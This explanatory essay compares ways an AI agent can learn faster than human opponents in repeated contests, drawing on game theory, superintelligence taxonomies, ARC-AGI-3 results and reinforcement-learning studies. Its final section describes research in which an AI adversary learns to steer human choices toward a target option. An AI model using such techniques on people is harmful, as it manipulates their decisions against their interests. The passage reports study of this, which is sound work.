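# Learning speed in samples, computation and wall-clock time: which kind gives an AI agent a strategic advantage

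## What "learning faster" can mean in a repeated contest

Learning speed is the rate at which an agent gets better at a task. Machine learning researchers measure it per observation, per unit of computation, or per unit of wall-clock time. A program that ranks first by one measure can rank last by another. In repeated contests such as trading, negotiation and games, the choice of measure also matters because one party's progress depends partly on how often the other is willing to meet.

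Suppose a person plays a long series of games against an AI agent that learns "a thousand times faster" than an ordinary program. This could describe at least three different agents. The first needs a thousandth of the observations, so if the ordinary program must see 5,000 of the person's moves to find a habit, this agent needs five. The second needs all 5,000 moves but computes a thousand times faster, doing in one second the reasoning that takes the ordinary program about 17 minutes. The third has neither ability but runs as a thousand copies, each of which can play a different person and share its observations with the others.

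Against one person who plays ten games a day, the agent that learns from few observations has the five moves it needs by the middle of the first day. The fast thinker waits 500 days for its 5,000 moves, as long as the ordinary program, because the person plays no faster against it. The thousand copies also wait 500 days, because 999 of them have nobody to play. If the copies play a thousand people instead, they collect 5,000 moves in half a day, but those moves help against any one person only to the extent that people share the habit.

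### Terms and accounting

The following terms keep these agents apart.

- A round is one exchange between the two parties, in which each acts and sees the result.
- A sample is one observation from the real opponent or environment. A simulated round does not count. Sample efficiency is how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.
- Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a learner uses, whether one after another or side by side.
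- A serial step is a step of thought that needs the result of the step before it. Serial speed is how many such steps a single agent completes per second.
- Copies are instances of the same agent that run at the same time and can share what they learn.
- Wall-clock time is time as the slower party's clock measures it.
- Pace is the number of rounds per unit of wall-clock time.

Two identities connect them:

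samples = pace × wall-clock time × number of opponents met at once

serial steps per round = serial speed ÷ pace

The identity for samples assumes that each round yields one observation. It does not include serial speed, and the other party can influence both the pace and the number of opponents. The identity for serial steps assumes that the agent can use the whole interval between rounds. If one party halves the pace of the rounds, its opponent collects half as many samples in a month but can take twice as many serial steps per round.

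The identity for serial steps can be applied to language models by counting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so one token is roughly one serial step. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) computes thinking time as the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. The paper's three small video games move on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has finished thinking. That number is serial speed divided by pace. Cutting it from 32,000 to 4,000 lowered the average score of an agent that plans at length from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with an eighth of the serial speed would also get 4,000 tokens if it played at the original, slower pace.

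How much an agent's decision time matters depends on whether the environment changes while the agent computes. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider et al., 2026) distinguishes synchronous environments, which change only when the agent acts, from real-time environments, which change at a set interval regardless. If the interval is long enough, the two are equivalent. In the paper's experiments, an agent trained only in the synchronous versions of two games lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50. Decision time also limits simpler controllers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a program that needs 100 milliseconds to reach a decision, which may be acceptable for rerouting network traffic every five seconds but is far too slow for scheduling transmissions at intervals below a millisecond.

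### The guessing game

The running example is a small game. In each round, a human secretly chooses heads or tails and an AI agent guesses the choice. The AI wins 1 if it guesses correctly and loses 1 otherwise. The human means to choose at random but unknowingly favours one side, choosing it 60% of the time, and each choice is independent of the earlier ones. At the start, the AI does not know which side the human favours. They play ten rounds a day.

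An AI that knew the favoured side would guess it every time. It would be right in six rounds out of ten on average and earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 a round, or 2 a day. An AI that guesses by tossing a fair coin earns nothing on average. Knowing the favoured side is therefore worth 0.2 a round, but the AI can learn which side it is only by watching rounds. The number of rounds it needs depends on its sample efficiency.

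Ten evenly spaced rounds a day leave 8,640 seconds for each. If the ordinary agent completes 50 serial steps per second (a round figure for illustration), it has 432,000 steps per round. The accounting for the different agents then looks like this:

| Agent | Samples a day | Serial steps per round | Compute a day (ordinary agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, one human | 10 | 432,000 | 1 |
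| Agent needing a thousandth of the samples, one human | 10, each doing the work of 1,000 | 432,000 | 1 or more |
| Agent thinking a thousand times faster, one human | 10 | 432 million | 1,000 |
| Thousand copies, one human | 10 | 432,000 in each copy | 1,000 |
| Thousand copies, a thousand humans | 10,000 | 432,000 in each copy | 1,000 |

If they all run all day, the fast thinker and the thousand copies use the same compute but arrange it differently. The fast thinker runs one chain of 432 million dependent steps, which can follow consequences further than any chain of 432,000 steps. The copies run a thousand of those shorter chains, which can examine a thousand separate possibilities. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls a problem inherently serial if each intermediate result shapes the next step and no shortcut preserves correctness. It lists sequential decision problems, which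 include most contests of many moves, among the likely cases. But the hypothesis concerns the worst case. A parallel method may still solve most instances that arise in practice, or give useful approximate answers, and the guessing game hardly needs a chain of reasoning.

The entry "1 or more" in the table reflects a common tradeoff between samples and computation. Some programs need fewer samples because they learn a model of their environment and practice inside it, but this practice takes extra computation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Newt, a program of this kind, with MR.Q, which does no such planning, over 10 million steps of interaction each. MR.Q reached higher scores in less wall-clock time, because Newt spent time building its model and simulating with it.

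The ranking reverses in a larger comparison. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compares three well-known learning algorithms trained on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. SAC stores and reuses old experience, TD-MPC2 learns a model and plans with it, and PPO learns from fresh experience that it soon discards. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in fewer interactions, but PPO often reached it in less wall-clock time because it gathered experience in 2,048 simulated environments at once.

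Part of PPO's lead comes from the set-up, because SAC and TD-MPC2 each ran in a single environment, as they usually do. Even so, PPO learned less from each interaction and won because its parallel copies of the environment gave it more interactions per hour. A laboratory needs only computing time to run 2,048 simulators, but matching an agent against 2,048 human opponents requires that many people willing to play.

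### Terms from game theory

The accounting shows how much an agent can observe and think. What the agent gains from this depends on how the other side behaves, which a few terms from game theory can describe.

A best response is the action that does best against what the other party is doing. Against a human who chooses heads 60% of the time, the best response is to guess heads every round, which earns 0.2 a round on average. Guessing heads in only 60% of rounds, to mirror the human, would be right 52% of the time and earn an average of 0.04.

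A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions, possibly random, where neither party gains by changing only its own action. In the guessing game's equilibrium, both sides choose by tossing a fair coin. The AI then guesses right half the time, so both sides have an expected payoff of zero, and neither can change this by choosing differently on its own.

Exploitation means using a regularity in the opponent's behaviour to gain more than equilibrium play would give. An informed AI does this when it earns 0.2 a round from the human's habit. This is risky because an AI that guesses heads every time is itself predictable, and a human who noticed could choose tails and win 1 in every round.

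Regret is how much less a learner earned than the best fixed action in hindsight would have. If the human chose heads in six of a day's ten rounds and tails in the other four, guessing heads every time would have earned 2. An AI that guessed right in five rounds earned 0, so its regret for the day is 2. Unlike a count of samples alone, regret includes the payoff a learner gives up while it is still learning.

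In some contests one side, the leader, commits to an action first, and the follower then plays its best response. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. For example, two drivers might approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Crossing while the other waits is worth 2, waiting while the other crosses is worth 1, both waiting is worth 0, and meeting in the middle is worth −5 to each. If one driver visibly commits to crossing, the other must choose between 1 for waiting and −5 for crossing, so the other waits and the leader gets 2. Leading is bad in the guessing game, where a human who had to settle on heads in full view would lose 1 every time. Whether an agent does better by adapting faster or by committing first therefore depends on the game.

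### Earlier ways of dividing up speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are defined here as in the wiki of the EA Forum, an online discussion forum. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

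In this scheme, speed corresponds to serial speed, and the collective form corresponds to copies. Sample efficiency has no category of its own and fits best under quality, which also covers much else. A contribution to Edge, a website of essays on science, is closer to the three agents described above. It lists faster processing, better learning algorithms and easy copying as separate advantages of machines, and suggests that better architectures and algorithms may matter more than processing power and memory.

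*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares speeding up one person with adding more people. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. The post concludes that a single fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, which must divide up its work and spend effort communicating, though the group may have more varied knowledge.

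The inference largely holds in a repeated contest. A fast thinker could play a thousand people by moving from game to game, as a chess master does in a simultaneous exhibition. It would collect as many samples as a thousand copies and still give each game an ordinary amount of thought, but like the copies, it would need a thousand people to play. With a single human opponent who plays ten rounds a day, neither faster thinking nor more copies would yield more than ten samples a day.

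Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, discuss data efficiency, which Bostrom's scheme does not name. They define an increase in data efficiency as an increase in the performance a system achieves with any given amount of data. In their model, a system with an amount of data d reaches performance f(d). More data always helps, but beyond some point each addition helps less. A more efficient learner might perform as if it had a fixed amount of extra data, f(d + c), or as if its data were multiplied, f(a × d). The agent that needs a thousandth of the samples is the case a = 1,000.

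Such a gain has two effects in their analysis. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less data, so that five moves do what 5,000 did. The performance effect is that the same data yields better performance, which matters less near a ceiling. The guessing game has a low ceiling, because no learner can average more than 0.2 a round against a human who keeps to the 60% habit. Tucker and colleagues also point out that better data efficiency does not change the ranking of competitors if everyone has the same algorithms. A better learner therefore changes who comes out ahead in a contest only if the other side lacks it.

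They avoid the word "sample" partly because it suggests statistical properties that they do not want to assume. The same caution applies to contests, because an opponent who adapts does not supply independent draws from a fixed source, and an observation from last month may describe a habit the opponent has since dropped. They add that some methods need little real-world data only because they use large amounts of simulated data, which takes computation and requires someone to build the simulator.

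OpenAI defines algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a given capability, and treats sample efficiency and training speed as separate measures. By its count, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That figure doesn't measure how many images the later programs needed for training.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) divide faster thinking into depth (faster sequential computation) and breadth (more parallel computation). They also list two other advantages, copying a system together with its memory and sharing experience between copies. But they warn that watching what happened to someone else may not be enough to learn how to decide, so a sample that one copy collects may be less useful to the others.

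## Learning from fewer interactions

Computing power can help an agent learn more from each round it observes, until the agent has used all the information in those rounds. It then has to wait for the next round to learn more. In the guessing game, the agent reaches that point almost immediately because the best method is to count.

### How many rounds the guessing game takes

Suppose the human favours heads. The AI watches for n rounds and then picks the side that came up more often. On average it counts 0.6n heads. The count typically differs from this average by one standard deviation, √(n × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49√n. The AI picks the wrong side if heads comes up in fewer than half the rounds, that is, if the count is more than 0.1n below its average.

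Over a few dozen rounds, the count closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average 5% of the time. The AI therefore picks the right side 95% of the time when

0.1n = 1.645 × 0.49√n

This gives √n = 8.06, so n is about 65. At ten rounds a day, that takes six and a half days. For 99% confidence, 2.326 replaces 1.645 and the AI needs about 130 rounds.

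The same calculation works for any habit of this kind. If the favoured side comes up with probability ½ + b, where b is the bias, then

n = 1.645² × (¼ − b²) ÷ b²

For a small bias b, the number of rounds needed is roughly 0.68 ÷ b², so a habit half as strong takes about four times as many rounds to find.

| Favoured side comes up | Bias | Rounds for 95% confidence | Days at ten rounds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
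| 70% of the time | 0.20 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 65 | 6.5 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 268 | 27 |
| 51% | 0.01 | about 6,760 | 676 |

For any fixed number of rounds, the AI's best test is to pick the side that came up more often, and neither a cleverer analysis nor a million times the compute would improve on it. A particular sequence with h heads and t tails has probability 0.6^h × 0.4^t if the human favours heads, and 0.4^h × 0.6^t if the human favours tails. The ratio of the first to the second is 1.5^(h − t), so the evidence depends only on the lead, h − t, and favours whichever side is ahead. The order of the choices adds no information, because each choice is independent of the others.

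The AI can stop as soon as one side leads by eight, rather than fixing the number of rounds in advance. At that point the odds are 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. Reaching that lead takes 37 rounds on average, though an unlucky run can last much longer than 65. Any agent that can count can use this rule, so it gives a more powerful agent no advantage.

The AI also doesn't have to be confident before it starts to profit. Suppose it always guesses the side that is ahead so far and tosses a coin when there is a tie. On average it will guess the less likely side in only 12.5 rounds, however long the game lasts. Each of those guesses earns −0.2 on average instead of 0.2, so the AI loses 12.5 × 0.4 = 5 in total by not knowing the human's habit at the start. An AI that knows the habit earns that much in two and a half days. Against one human who never changes the habit, better sample efficiency can gain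 the AI at most 5. If the human switches sides every week, the AI loses most of this amount again each week, and more if it doesn't notice the switch.

### What prior knowledge saves

Prior knowledge changes the AI's starting odds. Suppose it knows that nine out of ten people with a 60% habit favour heads. It then starts at 9 to 1, and a lead of two for heads raises the odds to about 20 to 1, just above the 19 to 1 that 95% confidence requires. Against a person who favours heads, this takes about ten rounds on average instead of 37.

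The same prior knowledge that saves rounds against typical opponents makes the AI less accurate against unusual ones, such as the tenth person, who favours tails. The AI now accepts tails only once tails leads by 13, and in about 44% of games against such a person, it wrongly settles on heads first.

It also helps an agent decide which habits to look for. A different human's favoured side might depend on the last two choices. The AI would then have to learn a favoured side for each of the four possible pairs, which takes about 4 × 65 = 260 rounds if the pairs are equally common. If the habit depends on the last five choices, there are 32 cases and the AI needs about 2,080 rounds, or nearly seven months. People who try to be random tend to switch sides too often, and an agent that already knows this can test for that habit first.

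People rely heavily on such knowledge when they learn something new. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple platform game so that objects such as ladders and monsters no longer looked like what they were, but kept the rules the same. Hiding the main visual cues together increased the time people took to finish from under two minutes to over 20.

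### Learning within a conversation and learning by changing weights

A language model can learn in two ways, each from a different kind of sample. During training, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, after each batch of text or practice tasks. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model still responds to its context window, the text it can take into account at once. If the window contains a record of the human's last 65 choices, the model can base its guesses on them without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

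When a model learns by updating its weights, the samples are tokens of training text and attempts at practice tasks. When it learns within a conversation, they are rounds against the current opponent or moves in the current game. A model might need trillions of tokens of training and then only a few rounds to adapt to a particular person. The training happens before the contest and takes none of the opponent's time.

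In-context learning lasts only as long as the record does. If an AI can see only the latest 15 rounds of the guessing game, it will pick the favoured side 79% of the time, however many rounds it has played. A better memory would raise this figure without more samples.

### How much training data people and AI need

Current AI systems learn far less efficiently from their training data than people do from theirs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on ten trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much data as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

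Patel's other examples come from physical skills. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world as training, Patel puts the total at a thousandth or less of what Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with one.

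One possible explanation is size. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, against roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights) in Patel's estimate of a leading model. He replies with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model. The formula predicts a model's error as

error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

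where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The size of the model and the amount of data contribute separate terms. If a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between them as well as possible, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times its former value without raising the error. Because the data term changes so slowly with D, this would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and sets it against a gap of thousands to millions.

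The argument is good evidence that enlarging today's models will not close the gap. It is weaker evidence about size in general, because DeepMind fitted the formula to one training method and to models far smaller than a brain. A different method might make better use of the same number of parameters.

A common objection to the comparison is that evolution has already done most of the brain's training. Patel answers that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in it. (At two bits per letter, the genome's 3 billion letters come to less than one gigabyte, which strengthens his point.) He thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process. In an interview with Patel, the scientist Adam Marblestone suggested that evolution built much of the complexity into the brain's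 loss functions, the signals that guide what a learner improves. Different parts of the brain might use different loss functions at different stages of development, which would amount to a curriculum.

But a small amount of inherited information can save a lot of experience. In the guessing game, a single bit specifies which side the human favours, and an AI that starts with that bit saves 65 rounds. The size of the genome limits how many facts evolution could store, but not how much data those facts save.

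Others object that a child also learns from sight, sound and touch. Patel estimates that including that input would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, still well below what the models get. He also points out that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This shows that no single sense is essential, but people who lack one still get a constant stream of experience from the others, and they choose much of it by deciding where to go and what to handle.

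Prior knowledge explains part of the driving comparison, because the teenager already knows what roads and pedestrians are. Patel's strongest evidence is about learning new skills after acquiring such general knowledge. He argues that an AI system needs examples from hundreds of human experts for each new skill, even after training on trillions of tokens, while a programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new language. The system may also attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would do it once or twice.

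That holds for skills stored in the weights. Within a conversation, the same models can often follow an unfamiliar notation after one example, or use new software after reading its manual once. Much of the remaining gap is between what a model can learn during a conversation and what it can retain afterward.

For game-playing programs, the gap also reflects their designers' goals. A program that practises against itself can play millions of games for the price of the computing time, so its designers had little reason to make it learn from a thousand. The number of games it plays is therefore poor evidence of how few it could learn from. Programs designed for scarce data need far fewer interactions, usually because they do more computation for each one. Similarly, developers of language models train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions, so, as Patel acknowledges, the training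 can be very inefficient and still be worthwhile.

In a repeated contest, once a developer has paid to train a model, the opponent's moves are the only data still in short supply. The developer's advantage then depends on how quickly the trained model learns something new.

### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, the best-known test of learning from few interactions is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and a player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so players aren't penalised for thinking slowly.

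The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines an action as a command that affects the state of the game. Reasoning and tool use don't add to an AI system's action count, however long they take. Restarting a level adds to the count, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. In the terms used here, an action is a round and what the player sees afterwards is a sample.

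The human baseline comes from members of the public whom the foundation paid to play in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, none of whom had seen it before. For each level, the foundation ranked those who finished by the number of actions they took and used the middle one, or the slower of the middle two, as the baseline. An AI system's score for a level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the foundation stops a system after five times the human number. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero.

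The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people finished each one. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.50%. Scores were much higher by September, but some of the rise came from changes to the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it becomes too long.

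In July, OpenAI had found that the official harness was discarding its model's reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Like the AI that could see only 15 rounds of the guessing game, it had been losing samples it had already collected.

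ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on 55 non-public games. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not specify the harness. The Claude Opus 5 figure is the official score as reported by Strands Agents, which makes agent software.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
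|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official, at release |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

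The fair comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, a large gain within two months. Many news reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses. The ability is far from universal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%.

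With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. By this measure, the best AI systems now learn new games from about half as many interactions as a typical person who finishes them. That advantage is much smaller than the thousandfold one of the imaginary agent at the start. The comparison may understate how much faster Astra learns, because every level takes some minimum number of moves even for a player who knows the rules.

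Action counts also reflect both learning and planning, because a player can save actions by discovering the rules sooner or by finding a shorter route once it knows them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes an agent that writes search programs to plan its route. In one run it cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of those. According to the paper, the agent was this efficient because it planned whole paths once it had understood the scene. ARC Prize similarly found that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once the models understand a game.

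People use a lot of actions too. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), 64 people played the public games while describing their thoughts aloud. Their 144 successful runs took 136,876 actions, or about 950 each. A run of that length would take about 95 days at the guessing game's pace of ten rounds a day.

These results apply only partly to contests with people. The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player who presses a key and sees a block move left has learned a rule from one sample. In the guessing game, one choice of heads shifts the odds only to 1.5 to 1, and even the best ARC-AGI-3 player would need 65 rounds, as many as a program that counts. The ARC-AGI-3 games also don't change their rules in response to the player, whereas a human opponent can adapt.

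### Adapting to an opponent within a few rounds

Experiments in which people play repeated games against algorithms come closer to a real contest. For a long time such experiments were hardly practical, because most learning algorithms needed far more rounds than a person would be willing to play. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games: Human Versus Machine*, put that limit at about 100 rounds. They tested people against one of the first algorithms that could adapt within that many rounds, and it did as well as people and sometimes better.

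Language models can adapt within a conversation, so they can start learning from the first round, but they don't always use what they learn. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), GPT-4, a model from 2023, played games of ten rounds. In one game, the two players had different favourite options but both did better if they chose the same one. When GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It had plenty of evidence of the pattern, since a player who tossed a coin would alternate for all ten rounds only once in 512 games on average. GPT-4 could also predict its partner's next choice when asked. It began to alternate only when the researchers had it make this prediction before each move, and the same instruction helped it coordinate with human players.

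GPT-4 made the opposite mistake in another game, where each player could cooperate or betray the other. If its partner betrayed it once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It responded to a single sample and not to the ones that followed. More rounds of the same kind would not have helped in either game, because GPT-4 already had the evidence it needed and did not act on it. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these failures may be gone.

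## Replacing interactions with computation

In the guessing game, extra computation can't reduce the number of rounds the AI needs, because counting already uses all the information each round reveals. Most learners, including a typical program that is learning to walk or play poker, extract only part of the information in each observation. Their developers can use more computation to extract more of it, or to let the program practise on a substitute for the real environment.

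### Reusing old observations

The easiest way to reduce the need for new observations is to reuse old ones. Many programs store what they observe and train on it repeatedly, a method called experience replay. After each new observation, the program uses stored examples to update its weights several times instead of once.

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how many samples this saves. They studied programs that learn to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, on 12 simulated control tasks. When a program made σ updates per observation, the number of samples it needed to reach a given score was close to

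samples = D + (β ÷ σ)^α

where D, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. D is a minimum that remains however often the program reuses its data.

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 100,000, and that the second term is 400,000 at one update per sample and halves whenever σ doubles.

| Updates per sample | Samples needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
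| 8 | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| 64 | 106,250 | 6.8 million |

Going from one update to eight costs two extra updates for each sample saved. Going from eight to 64 costs 128.

Heavy reuse can also make a program worse. The program may overfit, learning accidental features of the stored examples. After many updates, its network may also lose the ability to learn anything new. Rybkin and colleagues reduced both problems by using fewer examples in each update and making the updates smaller as σ rose.

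A developer can also spend the computation on a larger network. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* that more updates take more wall-clock time because they run one after another, while a larger network mostly adds operations that a chip can do in parallel. An agent with little time between rounds may therefore gain more from a larger network than from more updates.

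Size also affects how much a program can learn from each update. These programs learn partly from their own predictions, because the target for an action combines the immediate reward with the network's estimate of later rewards. Small networks produced poor targets, and using more examples per update then made their predictions on unseen data worse. To check this explanation, Fu and colleagues trained a second network only to match the first one's targets. The second network did badly when the first was small, even if the second was large.

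### An exact trade-off: learning parity with noise

The constant D comes from fitting a curve to experiments. In a problem called learning parity with noise, theorists can calculate how few samples are enough and compare the methods that use them.

In a harder version of the guessing game, for example, both players see 100 fair coins tossed before each round. The human has secretly picked some of these coins, and chooses heads if an odd number of them landed heads and tails otherwise. In one round out of ten, the human slips and makes the opposite choice. The AI has to find out which coins the human picked, and it can't do so gradually, because an AI with all but one of the coins right still predicts no better than chance.

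If the human never slipped, each round would give the AI one reliable equation. After a little over 100 rounds, the AI could solve the equations by the usual method of eliminating unknowns, in about a million steps. Slips ruin this method because a few false equations corrupt the whole solution.

*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) describes a brute-force alternative, in which the AI tries every possible set of coins and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors. About 250 rounds are almost always enough to identify the right set. But there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible sets, and a computer that checked a billion billion per second would need 40,000 years to try them all.

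Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a method that needs far less computation and far more data. It relies on the fact that if a coin lands the same way in two rounds, its effect cancels when the AI adds the two equations. The AI can proceed as follows:

1. It sorts the rounds into groups that agree on the first 20 coins.
2. Within each group, it adds one round to each of the others. The first 20 coins drop out of the resulting equations.
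3. It does the same for the next three blocks of 20 coins, which leaves equations about the last 20.
4. It tries all the sets of those 20 coins, of which there are only about a million.
5. It repeats the process for the other blocks, using the same rounds.

Each final equation combines 16 original rounds and their slips, so it is right only 51.4% of the time, and the AI needs tens of thousands of them. The AI also uses up about a million rounds at each of the four eliminations, because 20 coins can land in about a million ways.

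| Method | Rounds | Time at ten rounds a day | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, if the human never slips | just over 100 | about 10 days | about a million steps |
| Brute force | 250 | 25 days | 40,000 years at 10^18 sets per second |
| Blum, Kalai and Wasserman | about 4.3 million | nearly 1,200 years | seconds |

The number of samples that contain enough information about n coins grows only in proportion to n, according to *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024). The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman method uses 2^O(n/log n) samples and the same amount of time, where O means "up to a constant factor". The paper that introduced it, *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, left open whether any method could beat brute force by a similar margin with few samples. Vadim Lyubashevsky later found a method that takes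 2^O(n/log log n) time and needs only slightly more than n samples (n^(1+ε) for any small constant ε). It adds the few real equations together in many different combinations. This produces as many equations as the earlier method requires, but the combined equations are noisier than the real ones.

Researchers often assume that these running times are about the best achievable, but they have proved this only for algorithms that learn solely from averages over many samples.

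Prior knowledge can remove most of the difficulty. If the AI knows that exactly four of the 100 coins matter, it has only 3.9 million sets to try. Even without slips, extra computation can still replace some samples. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) compares elimination, which needs about n samples for n coins, with a slower search that needs only about k log n when k of the coins matter.

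An opponent could therefore reveal its whole method within a month and still be unpredictable in practice. Machines can use this protection more easily than people, who could hardly track dozens of coins in their heads. Human habits are usually simple enough that the shortage of samples matters more than the difficulty of the calculation.

### Practising inside a learned model

An agent that learns a model of its environment can practise situations it has never met, whereas replay only repeats past experience. The agent trains a network on its observations to predict the result of each action, then learns from attempts simulated with that network.

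EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, plans inside such a model. With about two hours of play per game on a standard set of Atari games, it reached a median score of 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned a model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to obtain diamonds, which takes thousands of consecutive decisions, by practising only inside that model.

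Both programs depend on what their data covers. EfficientZero V2 still did badly in some long games with rare rewards, where an agent has to find the reward before it can model how to get it. An agent that practises in its model for long enough may also find actions that work only because the model is wrong.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the method to people. They wanted an AI adversary that could steer human choices, but considered it infeasible to train one on live humans, who respond slowly and could not supply enough samples. They therefore trained a network to imitate people who had done the same task with no adversary present. They trained the adversary against this network and then tested it on new participants.

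In their first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer a target square. Before each choice, it decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just make the target better. The researchers fitted the imitation network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The imitation network chose it 76.4% of the time, so most of the effect carried over from the model to people.

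Simulated runs showed how the adversary did this. It rewarded the target early, until the player preferred it, and then assigned rewards to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. For example, some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after such a try.

The adversary needed to be trained on a model of the learner it would face. The one trained for humans led a simple learning algorithm to make the target choice only 55.2% of the time, and one trained for that algorithm led the model imitating humans to do so 58.1% of the time.

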